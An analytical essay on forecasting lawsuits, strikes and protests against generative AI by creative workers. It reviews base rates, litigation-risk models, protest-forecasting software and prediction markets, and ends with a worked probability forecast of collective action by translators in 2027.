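Calculating a base rate for mobilization requires data on groups that did nothing, which the main trackers of resistance to AI don't collect. Grohmann's *Tracker, AI & Worker Mobilization in Arts, Culture and Media* describes a University of Toronto database, built with Helena Wright, of strikes, protests and campaigns by cultural workers. It covers 107 unions, associations, collectives and coalitions in more than 25 countries. *Mapping worker-led AI governance in the global cultural industries* (2026) reports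 that hundreds of such organizations mobilized between 2022 and early 2026. If there are 400 comparable organizations worldwide, 107 gives a base rate of 27 percent, but if there are 4,000, the rate is under 3 percent.

The AI Resist List, which launched in May 2026, is broader. *The World Is Already Resisting AI* (Molnar, 2026) explains how a team from several research and advocacy groups compiled it. Two journalists who work in Arabic and Spanish did the first search, and nearly six in ten of the entries tied to a region come from outside the richer countries that dominate most coverage. The team listed initiatives only with their consent, except for one person whose story a lawsuit had already documented. That rule protects people at risk, but it probably leaves out some of the groups with the most to fear from publicity. The list also includes artworks and a browser plugin that slows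 chatbots down, so a forecaster would have to remove the entries that aren't mobilization.

It turns up cases that a search for copyright suits would miss. In Japan, a union petitioned a Tokyo labor commission to make IBM disclose the data behind an AI system that helped set wages, and the case ended in an agreement in the union's favor.

Unlike both, the Labor Action Tracker is meant to count every strike in the United States, whatever the cause. *Strikes Are Down, but Workers Are Rediscovering Their Power*, an article by its makers in Jacobin, reports that strikes rose in 2022 and 2023, fell sharply in 2024 and stayed low in 2025. The year of the Hollywood strikes, 2023, would therefore have been an unusually active baseline for a forecast. To turn the tracker's counts into rates, a forecaster also needs a denominator, such as the number of union contracts that expired each year.

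An analyst could correct the bias by starting from a list drawn up before the threat appeared, as McAdam and Boudet did when they chose 20 communities from federal reviews of energy projects. For musicians, the equivalent might be every union that belonged to the International Federation of Musicians in 2021, with a note of what each had done by 2026. The trackers would then help fill in the actions.

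### Checklists

Many managers would begin with a checklist instead of a base rate. The best known is in *Toward a Theory of Stakeholder Identification and Salience* (Mitchell, Agle and Wood, 1997). Power is a group's ability to make a firm do something it otherwise wouldn't. Legitimacy means that others regard the group's claim as proper. Urgency means that the claim matters a great deal to the group and can't wait. The more of these attributes managers see in a group, the more attention they should be expected to give it.

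*Who matters to CEOs?* (Agle, Mitchell and Sonnenfeld, 1999) surveyed the chief executives of 80 large American firms and found strong support for a link between a group's power, legitimacy and urgency and the attention executives gave it. *An investigation of stakeholder prioritization and engagement*, a survey of 244 managers, found that power and legitimacy together mattered most in how they ranked competing claims. Both studies measured managers' attention or priorities, but neither recorded whether the highly ranked groups went on to sue, strike or protest. There seems to be no published test of these attributes as a forecast of mobilization.

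The method would have worked unevenly on the cases here. A manager at Suno in early 2024 could have given the record labels all three attributes and expected opposition. A developer would probably have rated a rural town's residents low on power. The residents gained power later by filling a gymnasium and voting out council members, so a rating made beforehand would have missed it.

A checklist can produce forecasts if someone scores groups before they act and then counts how many at each score mobilize. If 12 of 40 groups with a score of three mobilize within two years, the forecast for the next such group is 30 percent. The scoring can be crude, since the psychologist Robyn Dawes showed in 1979 that adding up a few relevant factors with equal weights often predicts better than expert judgment. Checking the scores against outcomes matters more than refining them, because plausible rules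 can fail. For example, the rule that groups with an organization and an enforceable right act early failed across the six cases.

### Models of who gets sued

Lawsuits are easier to model than protests because courts record every filing. The most developed models concern securities class actions, in which shareholders sue a company for misleading them. Kim and Skinner (2012), in *Measuring securities litigation risk*, found that a company's industry, which researchers had used as a proxy for its risk, predicts these lawsuits relatively poorly on its own. Adding the company's size, growth and share price volatility improves predictions considerably.

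In *A New Approach to Measuring Litigation Risk* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2022), the professors Antonis Kartapanis and Christopher Yust explain that researchers "observe only companies that are sued and not companies that risk being sued". To find the companies at risk, Kartapanis and Yust identified internet addresses belonging to 40 law firms that represent shareholders and counted how often those firms opened each company's regulatory filings between 2012 and 2016.

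*Getting Back to the Source* (Kartapanis and Yust, 2024) covers 17,179 firm-years, each representing one company in one year. Shareholders sued in 3.2 percent of them, so a model that always predicted "no suit" would be useless despite being right 96.8 percent of the time. Kartapanis and Yust therefore looked at precision, the share of predicted suits that occurred, and recall, the share of actual suits that the model predicted.

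They issued warnings for the riskiest 3 percent of firm-years. A sample of 1,000 firm-years would have 30 warnings and about 32 lawsuits, and warnings placed at random would be right about once. On data not used to fit it, their model beat Kim and Skinner's by more than 30 percent in both precision and recall, though they describe the gain as small in absolute terms. For example, if Kim and Skinner's model got five of 30 warnings right, theirs would get six or seven.

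The same data also cover a simpler signal, the notices that shareholder lawyers often publish to say they are "investigating" a company, partly to find clients. Such notices appeared in 1,067 firm-years, and in 43 percent of those a suit followed or had already begun in the same year. In 326 of the 554 firm-years with a suit, a notice had appeared by the day of filing. Used as a forecast, the notices would have had a recall of 59 percent and a precision of about 35 percent. Both figures would be lower for advance warning, because some notices appeared on the day of the suit.

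Lawyers sometimes announce that they are investigating an AI product before they sue over it. In October 2022 Matthew Butterick put up a website saying that he was investigating GitHub Copilot, and he sued a few weeks later. Watching what a dozen class action firms advertise for is a reasonable way to predict which group of creators will sue next. It would catch few suits by large companies, whose own lawyers don't need to advertise.

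*Predicting litigation likelihood and time to litigation for patents* (2016) models whether a patent will end up in court and how long that will take, and finds that a patent's links to earlier patents, especially litigated ones, help predict both. Because litigated patents are so rare, the researchers add artificial examples to the training data. In their illustration, 140 litigated patents among 6,640 become 840 among 8,040, which raises the share from about 2 to 10 percent. This helps the model distinguish litigated patents from the rest, but anyone who reads its output as a probability without correcting for the change will expect far too many lawsuits.

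### Do plaintiffs follow the money?

Jing argues that content owners sue only AI companies that can pay, relying partly on Cohen, Gurun and Kominers (2014). Their paper, *Patent Trolls*, studied companies that make no products and buy patents to collect fees or sue. A company with cash holdings one standard deviation above another's was roughly twice as likely to be sued by them. Profits from a division unrelated to the disputed patent attracted almost as many suits as profits from the related one.

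The same study limits the comparison with AI, because the New York Times, Getty and the record labels resemble companies that make products. Cohen and colleagues found that cash did not drive patent suits between such companies, which were if anything slightly less likely to sue a cash-rich rival. Cash did not drive contract, labor or securities suits either. Even among the patent firms, the pattern came mostly from large ones, and small inventors showed no preference for cash-rich targets.

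Jing also notes that securities class actions concentrate on companies with high market values, which fits Kim and Skinner's finding on size. *Predicting Securities Fraud Settlements and Amounts* (2012) finds market value useful for predicting how much a company will pay to settle. But large companies have usually caused larger losses, so lawyers may be drawn by the possible award rather than by the company's cash. For AI, this suggests looking at how many works a developer copied and how many customers it has, as well as how much money it has raised.

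All these models estimate a defendant's chance of being a target, but forecasting mobilization requires estimating whether the people harmed will act. A model could predict that OpenAI will face more suits in 2027 without indicating whether they will come from photographers, game designers or textbook authors.

### How lawsuits end

A ruling can trigger suits by other groups, so a forecaster would also want to predict how pending cases will end. *Limits of Predictability in Civil Litigation* (Lera, Firouzi and colleagues, 2026) covers 102,721 civil cases from 12 American states. At each document in a case, its model estimated how likely the plaintiff was to win, lose or settle, without using anything that came later. The best predictor was how the most similar earlier cases had ended.

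The model was right 61 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent for always guessing a settlement. When it assigned a win or a loss a probability above 90 percent, it was right 95 to 97 percent of the time, but it was that confident for only about one document in 20. Intellectual property cases were among the hardest to predict. Federal cases were harder than state ones, and cases with companies on either side were harder than cases between individuals. The big AI copyright suits are federal intellectual property cases that involve companies.

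Among cases of similar length, forecasts were no more certain late in the case, when more information was available, than at the start. That fits the publishers' suit against Anthropic, where the judge seemed to lean one way and then the other within nine days.

When a group is waiting for a court ruling, uncertainty about the ruling limits any forecast of what the group will do. Suppose an association will sue with 60 percent probability if a pending ruling favors owners, and with 10 percent probability if it doesn't. If the two outcomes are equally likely, the forecast is 35 percent, and further research into the association won't move it far from there until the judge decides.

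### Software that forecasts protests

EMBERS, a system that a group of American universities and companies built for the US intelligence agencies' research arm, has one of the best-documented records of predicting collective action. *'Beating the news' with EMBERS* (Ramakrishnan, Butler and colleagues, 2014) describes how it worked. From November 2012, it collected tweets, news, blogs, exchange rates and other public data on ten Latin American countries and sent out about 40 warnings a day without human help. Each warning gave a date, a city, the kind of people who would protest, their reason and a probability. MITRE, an independent organization, scored the warnings every month against protests reported in newspapers.

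Five models ran in parallel. One searched for announcements of planned protests, such as a union's call to strike next Saturday. Another related the volume of protest-related words and economic data to past unrest. A third tracked new vocabulary on Twitter, a fourth tracked how calls to act spread between users, and a baseline model projected past rates forward.

Muthiah, Butler and colleagues (2016), in *EMBERS at 4 years*, report the scores.

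| | After 12 months | After 24 months | After 36 months | Target for month 36 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average lead time | 3.9 days | 7.5 days | 9.8 days | 7 days |
| Precision | 59% | 94% | 87% | 80% |
| Recall | 80% | 65% | 79% | 80% |
| Accuracy of details, out of 4 | 2.6 | 3.1 | 3.4 | 3.5 |

Lead time here is the number of days between a warning and newspaper reports of the protest. Precision and recall are also more lenient than they appear, because a warning could count as a match even if it got some details wrong. Still, in 2013 the full system produced almost twice as many perfect matches as a forecast that projected past rates.

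The system did best when protesters announced their plans. During the huge Brazilian protests of June 2013, about 68 percent of its warnings came from the model that looked for announcements. The system missed the start of those protests and then predicted their growth. Two other misses came from trouble reading dates. In March 2015 it failed to foresee the size of new Brazilian protests because engineers had adapted its date-reading software from Spanish to Portuguese too simply. In December 2014 it missed the scale of a Mexican protest because the software didn't recognize the hashtag advertising it, #1Dmx, as a date (December 1). Current language models would probably avoid both mistakes.

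Using only social media shortened the average lead time by 55 percent. Leaving out social media lengthened lead time but reduced recall by a third. Organizers announced large events in the press well in advance, while smaller ones appeared only in online discussion.

The EMBERS method is best suited to predicting opposition from neighbors of data centers, because officials publish hearing dates and residents organize openly online. It could also pick up strike votes. It is poorly suited to lawsuits, which lawyers prepare in private, and to other slow cases. EMBERS learned from hundreds of protests a month, whereas all collective action against generative AI so far might equal a few months of its data. A ten-day warning would also be of little use to a company deciding whether to release a product next year.

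### Forecasting platforms and prediction markets

Other forecasters rely on judgment. On Metaculus, people and AI systems submit probabilities, and the site scores them once the answer is known. On prediction markets such as Kalshi and Polymarket, traders buy contracts that pay $1 if an event happens, so a price of 30 cents implies a chance of about 30 percent.

AI systems have recently caught up with skilled people at forecasting. Ben Wilson's *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (2026) compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best AI systems on Metaculus questions from May to August 2026. The professionals led by 0.26 points per question, a statistical tie, down from 20 points in spring 2025. AFP's *Start-ups are betting on AI to predict the future* (2026) reports that in September an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, which is open to people and machines, for the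 first time, and that another AI system came second.

Those contests mix questions on many subjects, so a tie between people and machines doesn't show that either can predict a lawsuit by illustrators. No one seems to have published an accuracy record for forecasts of AI lawsuits, settlements or strikes, and a few resolved questions would be too few to establish one. If a perfectly calibrated market priced ten such events at 20 percent each, between zero and four of them would happen 97 percent of the time. It would take about 50 questions to tell that market from one whose 20 percent events happened 40 percent of the time.

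Platforms have a bias similar to the trackers'. Someone must think of a group before anyone can forecast its actions, and question writers tend to choose disputes that are already in the news. Writers will ask whether The New York Times will settle with OpenAI, but probably no one in 2024 would have asked whether Harpersville, Alabama, would restrict data centers.

Prediction markets can also overprice unlikely events that are years away. Suppose the true chance that a group sues within two years is 3 percent. A trader who buys "no" at its fair price of 97 cents will probably gain 3 cents, or about 1.5 percent a year, which is less than a savings account pays. Unless the exchange pays interest on deposits, few people will make that trade, so the price of "yes" can stay too high for months.

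An AI system can estimate in an afternoon the chance that each of 500 occupations will mobilize. Paying ten professionals to do this every month would be too expensive. Scoring the AI forecasts two years later would produce a dataset that, unlike the trackers, includes groups that did not mobilize.

### Asking people what they will do

Surveys ask affected people directly whether they will act, but many who say they will do not. *Potentials, Networks, Motivations, and Barriers* (1987), by Bert Klandermans and Dirk Oegema, reports interviews with residents of a Dutch community around the time of a large 1983 peace demonstration in The Hague. About three-quarters sympathized with the demonstration's aims, about 10 percent intended to go, and about 4 percent went.

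On those figures, two and a half times as many people intended to take part as did, and almost 20 times as many were sympathetic. If 1,000 members of an association say they will join a protest against an AI product, a forecaster might expect about 400 to turn up. One demonstration is thin evidence for that ratio, but the psychological studies that van Zomeren and colleagues pooled show a similar pattern. In them, perceived injustice predicted behavior less well than it predicted attitudes and intentions.

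Surveys are even less useful for predicting lawsuits, because a few people can file one. Three illustrators sued Stability AI, and a poll of thousands could have found the same average opinion without them. For strikes, a formal vote is more useful than a survey because it gives union leaders the power to call a strike. But the vote can come long before the strike, as it did for video game performers, who voted 98 percent in favor ten months before theirs began.

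### Kuran's case that the start is unpredictable

Better surveys might not make mobilization predictable. In *Now Out of Never* (1991), Timur Kuran argued that the onset of some uprisings will always surprise people. People hide risky opinions, and they may not know their own threshold, meaning how many others would have to speak out before they would. If one person's threshold can determine whether one person protests or everyone does, as in Granovetter's model, observers can't predict the result.

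Kuran's evidence included a survey conducted a few months after the Berlin Wall fell, which asked East Germans whether they had expected a peaceful revolution a year earlier. Five percent said yes, 18 percent said yes but not so fast, and 76 percent said it had come as a complete surprise. Kuran also explained why such revolutions seem obvious later. Once opposition is safe, people have reason to stress how discontented they always were, and historians find plenty of evidence that was not available beforehand. Someone who identifies triggers after a lawsuit likewise has evidence that a forecaster would have lacked.

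Political scientists have replied that forecasts can identify where trouble is likely without predicting the exact date. In *A Global Model for Forecasting Political Instability* (2010), Jack Goldstone and colleagues used a handful of facts about each country, including its type of government and infant mortality, to distinguish countries heading for serious instability from stable ones two years ahead, with more than 80 percent accuracy. This is real skill, but when crises are rare, most warnings can still be false. If 2 percent of countries face a crisis in a given period, and the model classifies both the stable and the unstable ones correctly 80 percent of the time, more than 90 percent of its warnings will be false.

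Replying from their experience with EMBERS, Muthiah and colleagues sort protests by whether the cause and timing are known in advance. Both are known for planned protests, which EMBERS predicted well. Spontaneous protests have a known cause but no known date, and it is hard to tell which incident will trigger them. The researchers accept that nobody may be able to foresee the start of truly new movements, but they think models can follow a movement's momentum once it starts.

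Kuran's argument also depends on people hiding their views. It applies best to employees who fear for their jobs, such as the Amazon workers who signed their 2025 letter anonymously, and to freelancers with one or two clients. The record labels had no reason to conceal their hostility to Suno, and a union's contract has a stated expiry date. Much of the mobilization against AI so far has come from organizations like these. Their timing is still hard to predict, mainly because they negotiate and prepare legal action in private, so a better-informed outsider could narrow the range of likely dates.

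Some uncertainty about individual groups also averages out. If 20 unrelated groups each have a 16 percent chance of acting within a year, the chance that at least one of them acts is 97 percent, and the most likely number is three. A company could plan for three disputes without knowing which groups will bring them. But this calculation assumes the groups are unrelated. One appeals court ruling on AI training could raise or lower the chances of all 20 at once, so the company might face none of those disputes or ten.

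## A worked forecast: will translators act?

Translators are a good test case for these methods because capable AI reached them before it reached musicians, illustrators or programmers. Neural machine translation, which learns from large numbers of translated sentences, arrived in 2016. *Quebec Translators in the Age of AI* (Bowker and Rodrigues, 2026) describes a decade of upheaval since then. Translators' associations have issued manifestos, lobbied parliaments and held protest meetings, so translators have already mobilized in the broad sense. It is still unclear whether they will sue or strike.

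### Lost work and lower pay

Surveys provide most of the evidence of lost work.

| Who answered | When | What they reported |
|---|---|---|
| Translators among 787 members of Britain's Society of Authors | January 2024 | 36% had lost work to generative AI; 43% said it had reduced their income |
| 197 members of Quebec's professional association | November–December 2025 | 29.4% were thinking of leaving the profession because of AI; 17.8% were undecided |

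Of about 2,750 people invited to take the Quebec survey, 499 started it and 175 finished. Translators who have lost work have more reason to answer such surveys, but those who have already left the trade may never receive them, so the percentages could be too high or too low.

*Lost in Translation* (Frey and Llanos-Paredes, 2025) compared American local labor markets from 2010 to 2023 and found that translators' employment grew more slowly where people used Google Translate more. It estimated that the country had about 28,000 fewer new translation jobs as a result. *AI and Jobs* (Qiao, Rui and Xiong, 2023) found that translators on a large freelancing platform earned about 30 percent less from translation after ChatGPT's release.

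Translators are less hostile to the technology than the losses might suggest. In Quebec, 44 percent had mixed feelings about AI in their profession, over a quarter were positive and just over 20 percent were negative. When Bowker and Rodrigues asked translators how they were sustaining their careers, they mostly chose specialization and training, and fewer mentioned working with other translators. In these respects translators look more like programmers, who have organized little resistance, than like visual artists.

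### Clients, rights and organizations

Just over half of the Quebec respondents worked for themselves, 37 percent worked for translation agencies, and 9 percent were on staff elsewhere, for example at a bank. European surveys find a similar share of freelancers. Clients can stop sending freelancers work without dismissing anyone, which makes the loss harder to see and to contest.

Literary translators usually start out owning the copyright in their translations. French, German and British law all treat the translator as an author, but in the United States a written contract can make a commissioned translation a "work made for hire", which the client owns from the start. People who translate manuals, contracts and websites generally sign away any rights they have. A translator of novels might therefore be able to sue over AI training, while a translator of user manuals usually could not.

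| Country | Main bodies | What they can do |
|---|---|---|
| United States | American Translators Association; American Literary Translators Association (ALTA); unions for some interpreters | Lobby and advise; only the unions can bargain collectively |
| Britain | Translators Association, within the Society of Authors; Institute of Translation and Interpreting | Check contracts, lobby and campaign |
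| France | French Literary Translators' Association (ATLF); SFT, for all translators; ATAA, for film and television | Negotiate with publishers and lobby |
| Germany | VdÜ, for literary translators, within the union ver.di; BDÜ, for translators and interpreters | VdÜ can agree on pay rules with publishers |

ATLF has the most experience negotiating with an industry. It signed codes of practice with French publishers in 1984, 1993 and 2012, according to its magazine, TransLittérature.

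### What translators have done so far

France has the best-documented campaign. ATLF surveyed its profession in December 2022 about post-editing, the job of correcting machine output. In March 2023, four months after ChatGPT's release, ATLF and ATLAS (2023), an association that promotes literary translation, published a manifesto. That November, CEATL, the European council of literary translators' associations, demanded authorization, payment and transparency in its *Déclaration sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2023). ATLF (2025) later drafted a contract clause in which the publisher and the translator both promise not to use AI translation software.

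The first call for a strike came from translators outside publishing, who explain their aims in IA-lerte générale's *Whistleblowing on AI*. ATLF's *Rapport d'activité 2025* (2026) describes the day of mobilization that followed, which ATLF and a collective called En chair et en os ("In the Flesh") organized for September 30, 2025, the feast of Saint Jerome, the patron saint of translators. About 30 people came to the Paris meeting, another 30 joined online, and about ten met in a Montpellier bookshop. France has about ten thousand literary translators, according to an article summary in the Bibliothèques numériques de la Défense, the French defense ministry's digital library. Turnout was therefore under 1 percent, even if all 70 or so participants were literary translators.

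A sharper dispute began in December 2025. ATLF (2025) and En chair et en os said that Harlequin, the romance publisher owned by HarperCollins, had phoned several dozen regular translators one after another to end their work. An agency called Fluent Planet would run the books through translation software and hire freelancers to correct the result. Because the translators were classed as authors, they had no right to notice or unemployment benefits, even after 20 years. ATLF later reported that some of them could do this post-editing for Fluent Planet at a third of the translation rate.

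HarperCollins France confirmed only that it was "conducting tests" and denied that it had translated any collection by machine alone, according to Publishers Weekly's *Harlequin France to Test AI Translation* (2026). Romance readers protested, and ATLF's (2025) list of supporters included booksellers, screenwriters and Spanish translators. Unlike junior programmers, the translators had a named opponent and a dated event, and they knew who else was affected, but ATLF's next step was still to ask for a meeting.

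ATLF may not be able to do much more. Its *Rapport d'orientation 2026* (2026) describes a split over whether to become a union, which a lawyer said would require dissolving the association. Talks with publishers on a new code of practice should have begun in November 2025, but ATLF suspended them. Five board members then left, including the president and vice president. The association ended 2025 in deficit, and its main public funder postponed a decision on a €50,000 grant. The remaining board members want to return to the talks first, which makes a lawsuit less likely.

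In Britain, members have pushed their leaders toward a harder line. The Society of Authors helped launch an international charter for the ethical use of generative AI on October 15, 2026 (Albanese, *Authors, Industry Groups Announce Global ‘Charter’*, 2026). It withdrew the following week after a backlash from members (The Bookseller, *Society of Authors withdraws from Ethical AI Charter after member backlash*, 2026).

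In the United States, ALTA co-filed a brief in the copyright litigation against OpenAI. In Spain, book translators offer publishers a free stamp for human translations (ACE Traductores, *Sello de traducción humana*), and audiovisual translators are collecting signatures (ATRAE, *Traducción humana*). A stamp makes some sense because readers can't reliably recognize an AI literary translation but prefer the human one two times out of three, according to *Readers can't spot AI translations but still prefer humans* (The Publisher, 2026).

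Interpreters, who translate speech, are more often employees or work together in one place. *Immigration Court Interpreters Unionize in North Carolina* (Pinto Ruiz, 2026) describes contract court interpreters holding a phased strike for better rates. *Interpreters Are Suffering Worse Working Conditions as Employers Integrate AI* (Thompson, 2026) reports complaints of heavier workloads and burnout at LanguageLine Solutions, an American interpreting company. *« Le français en paye le prix »* (Rebei, 2026) reports that Canadian unions attacked cuts at the federal Translation Bureau in October 2026, just before contract talks. Any strike over AI translation will probably involve people like these.

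### The question and its rules

A first version of the question might ask whether a translators' organization will sue or call a work stoppage over machine translation by the end of 2027. IA-lerte générale's strike call arguably settled that in 2025, although translators held meetings instead of stopping work. A stricter version is more useful:

*Between December 6, 2026 and December 31, 2027, will translators or interpreters in the United States, Britain, France or Germany file a collective lawsuit or carry out a work stoppage over AI translation?*

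- A lawsuit counts if a translators' or interpreters' organization files it, or if translators file it on behalf of a class. A general authors' body counts only if it sues specifically for translators.
- The court filing or strike announcement must complain about AI doing translators' or interpreters' work, or about developers copying translations to train AI. Other complaints may appear beside it.
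- A stoppage counts if at least 20 people refuse work for a full day and the organizers or a news outlet report it. A call to strike is not enough.
- Evidence must be public by January 31, 2028.

Applying the rules to past events shows whether they are clear enough.

| Event | Would it have counted? |
|---|---|
| French strike call, September 2025 | No, because the organizers reported only meetings |
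| French publishers' and authors' bodies suing Meta over AI training, March 2025 | No, because they did not sue specifically for translators |
| ALTA's brief in the OpenAI litigation | No, because ALTA did not file the lawsuit |
| North Carolina interpreters' strike, 2026 | No, because it was about rates |

### The calculation

Every weight, multiplier and probability below is an estimate made for this forecast. Only the dates and counts come from the record.

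1. **Start with translators' own record.** Translators have faced ChatGPT for 48 months. None of the actions described here meets the rules, so the count is zero. A rate of zero would mean that translators could never act, so a common correction treats a count of zero as half an event. That gives 0.5 ÷ 48, or 0.0104 actions a month, and a 13 percent chance over the 13 months of the question. Counting from the arrival of neural translation in 2016 would give only 5 percent.

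2. **Add a reference class.** The closest comparisons are the four subgroups of individuals who had neither a company nor a strong union behind them. Illustrators sued after 5 months, non-union voice actors after 16 and programmers after 17, while stock contributors have gone 52 months without a collective suit. Three suits in 90 group-months make a rate of 0.0333 a month, or a 35 percent chance over 13 months. That is probably too high, because three of the four groups attracted attention partly by suing.

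3. **Combine them.** Translators' own record gets two-thirds of the weight and the comparison groups get one-third. The combined rate is 0.0181 a month, which gives a base rate of 21 percent.

4. **Adjust for translators' circumstances.** Rights and organization did not reliably bring early action in the other cases, so these adjustments are small.

| Factor | Multiplier | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Enforceable right | 0.8 | Many translators sign away copyright, and authors or publishers may sue instead |
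| Standing organization | 0.8 | The bodies exist, but most prefer to negotiate or lobby, and ATLF is short of money |
| Paying market | 1.0 | Publishers buy post-editing more than licenses, which keeps some translators in work and angers others |
| Growth in AI lawsuits | 1.5 | Lawyers can now copy complaints from other cases |

The four multiply to 0.96, so they almost cancel out and leave a rate of 0.0173 a month.

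5. **Add a calendar.** Several events could make action cheaper or more urgent:

   - About ten independent French publishers expect to send AI companies their first formal notices by the end of 2026, according to Livres Hebdo's *Livres piratés* (2026). If they sue, their translators could join them or reuse their evidence.
   - A French Senate bill would presume that developers had used authors' works, including translations, and leave it to the developers to prove otherwise. ATLF expected a Senate debate in April 2026. The bill would remove one of the hardest parts of a translator's case.
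   - In the United States, Congress was debating the Language Access for All Act, which would stop AI from replacing human translators, according to Machine Translate's *August 2026 newsletter* (2026).
   - Motions that could settle fair use in the record labels' first case against Suno are due on June 22, 2027.
   - The next Saint Jerome's day, September 30, 2027, is a natural date for a protest, since French translators have already used it for one.

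Since most of these dates are uncertain, the forecast doubles the monthly rate for September through December 2027. By then, some of the legal questions may have answers, and Saint Jerome's Day will give organizers a deadline.

6. **Convert the rates into probabilities.** The first nine months have a rate of 0.0173 and the last four a rate of 0.0347. The hazard formula gives

P = 1 − exp(−(0.0173 × 9 + 0.0347 × 4)) = 1 − exp(−0.295) ≈ 26 percent.

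The chance that translators act by August 31, 2027 is 14 percent.

A second estimate, made separately for each type of action, is similar. It puts the chance of an American class action at 8 percent, a French lawsuit at 7 percent, a British or German lawsuit at 3 percent, and a stoppage in any of the four countries at 6 percent. If these are independent, the chance of at least one is 1 − (0.92 × 0.93 × 0.97 × 0.94), or 22 percent. The agreement is only mildly reassuring, because both estimates depend on the same judgments about translators' rights and organizations.

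### How far one assumption moves the answer

The least certain choice is how much weight to give the four comparison groups. Changing only that produces the following forecasts.

| Weight on comparison groups | Chance by December 31, 2027 |
|---|---|
| None | 16% |
| One-third (used above) | 26% |
| Two-thirds | 34% |
| All | 42% |

The top row fits the view that translators have gone four years without a qualifying action because they have settled into adapting, and the bottom row fits the view that they are about to follow the illustrators. The low end falls to 8 percent if the forecaster also removes the adjustments for growing litigation and the autumn of 2027. A fair range is therefore 8 to 42 percent, with a central estimate of 26 percent.

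Although this range is wide, a publisher planning to replace its translators in 2027 should not assume that a collective lawsuit or strike is inevitable. A one-in-four chance is still high enough to plan for. The forecast covers all translators and interpreters in four countries, so the chance that any particular publisher faces such action is much smaller. A public campaign like the one against Harlequin is far more likely than a lawsuit or strike.

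### What should change the forecast

The calculation depends heavily on the count of zero qualifying actions by translators since ChatGPT's release. If a search of court records or strike reports turned up one, translators' own rate would triple and the forecast would rise to 41 percent. Checking for overlooked cases would probably improve the forecast more than refining any of the multipliers.

Other observations should move it by less. The revised percentages are again estimates.

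| Observation | New forecast |
|---|---|
| Documents show that a publisher's AI system learned from its own translators' work | 40% |
| A union with interpreters at risk holds a strike vote that mentions AI | 40% |
| A second large publisher ends work with its translators, as Harlequin allegedly did | 35% |
| ATLF resumes talks with publishers and AI is on the agenda | 22% |
| An American appeals court rules broadly that training is fair use | 21% |

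The first two would matter most because each would give translators something they now lack, either proof of copying or the power to stop work together. Documents about training data could realistically emerge, since ATLF expected the Harlequin affair to turn to the data behind Fluent Planet's system. ATLF has also planned to collect testimony about suspected AI use at another French publisher, Prisma. More manifestos should barely change the forecast, because translators have been publishing them since 2023 without going to court.

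The forecast should also fall as time passes without action. If translators have not acted by September 1, 2027, only four months remain, and the forecast should drop to 13 percent.
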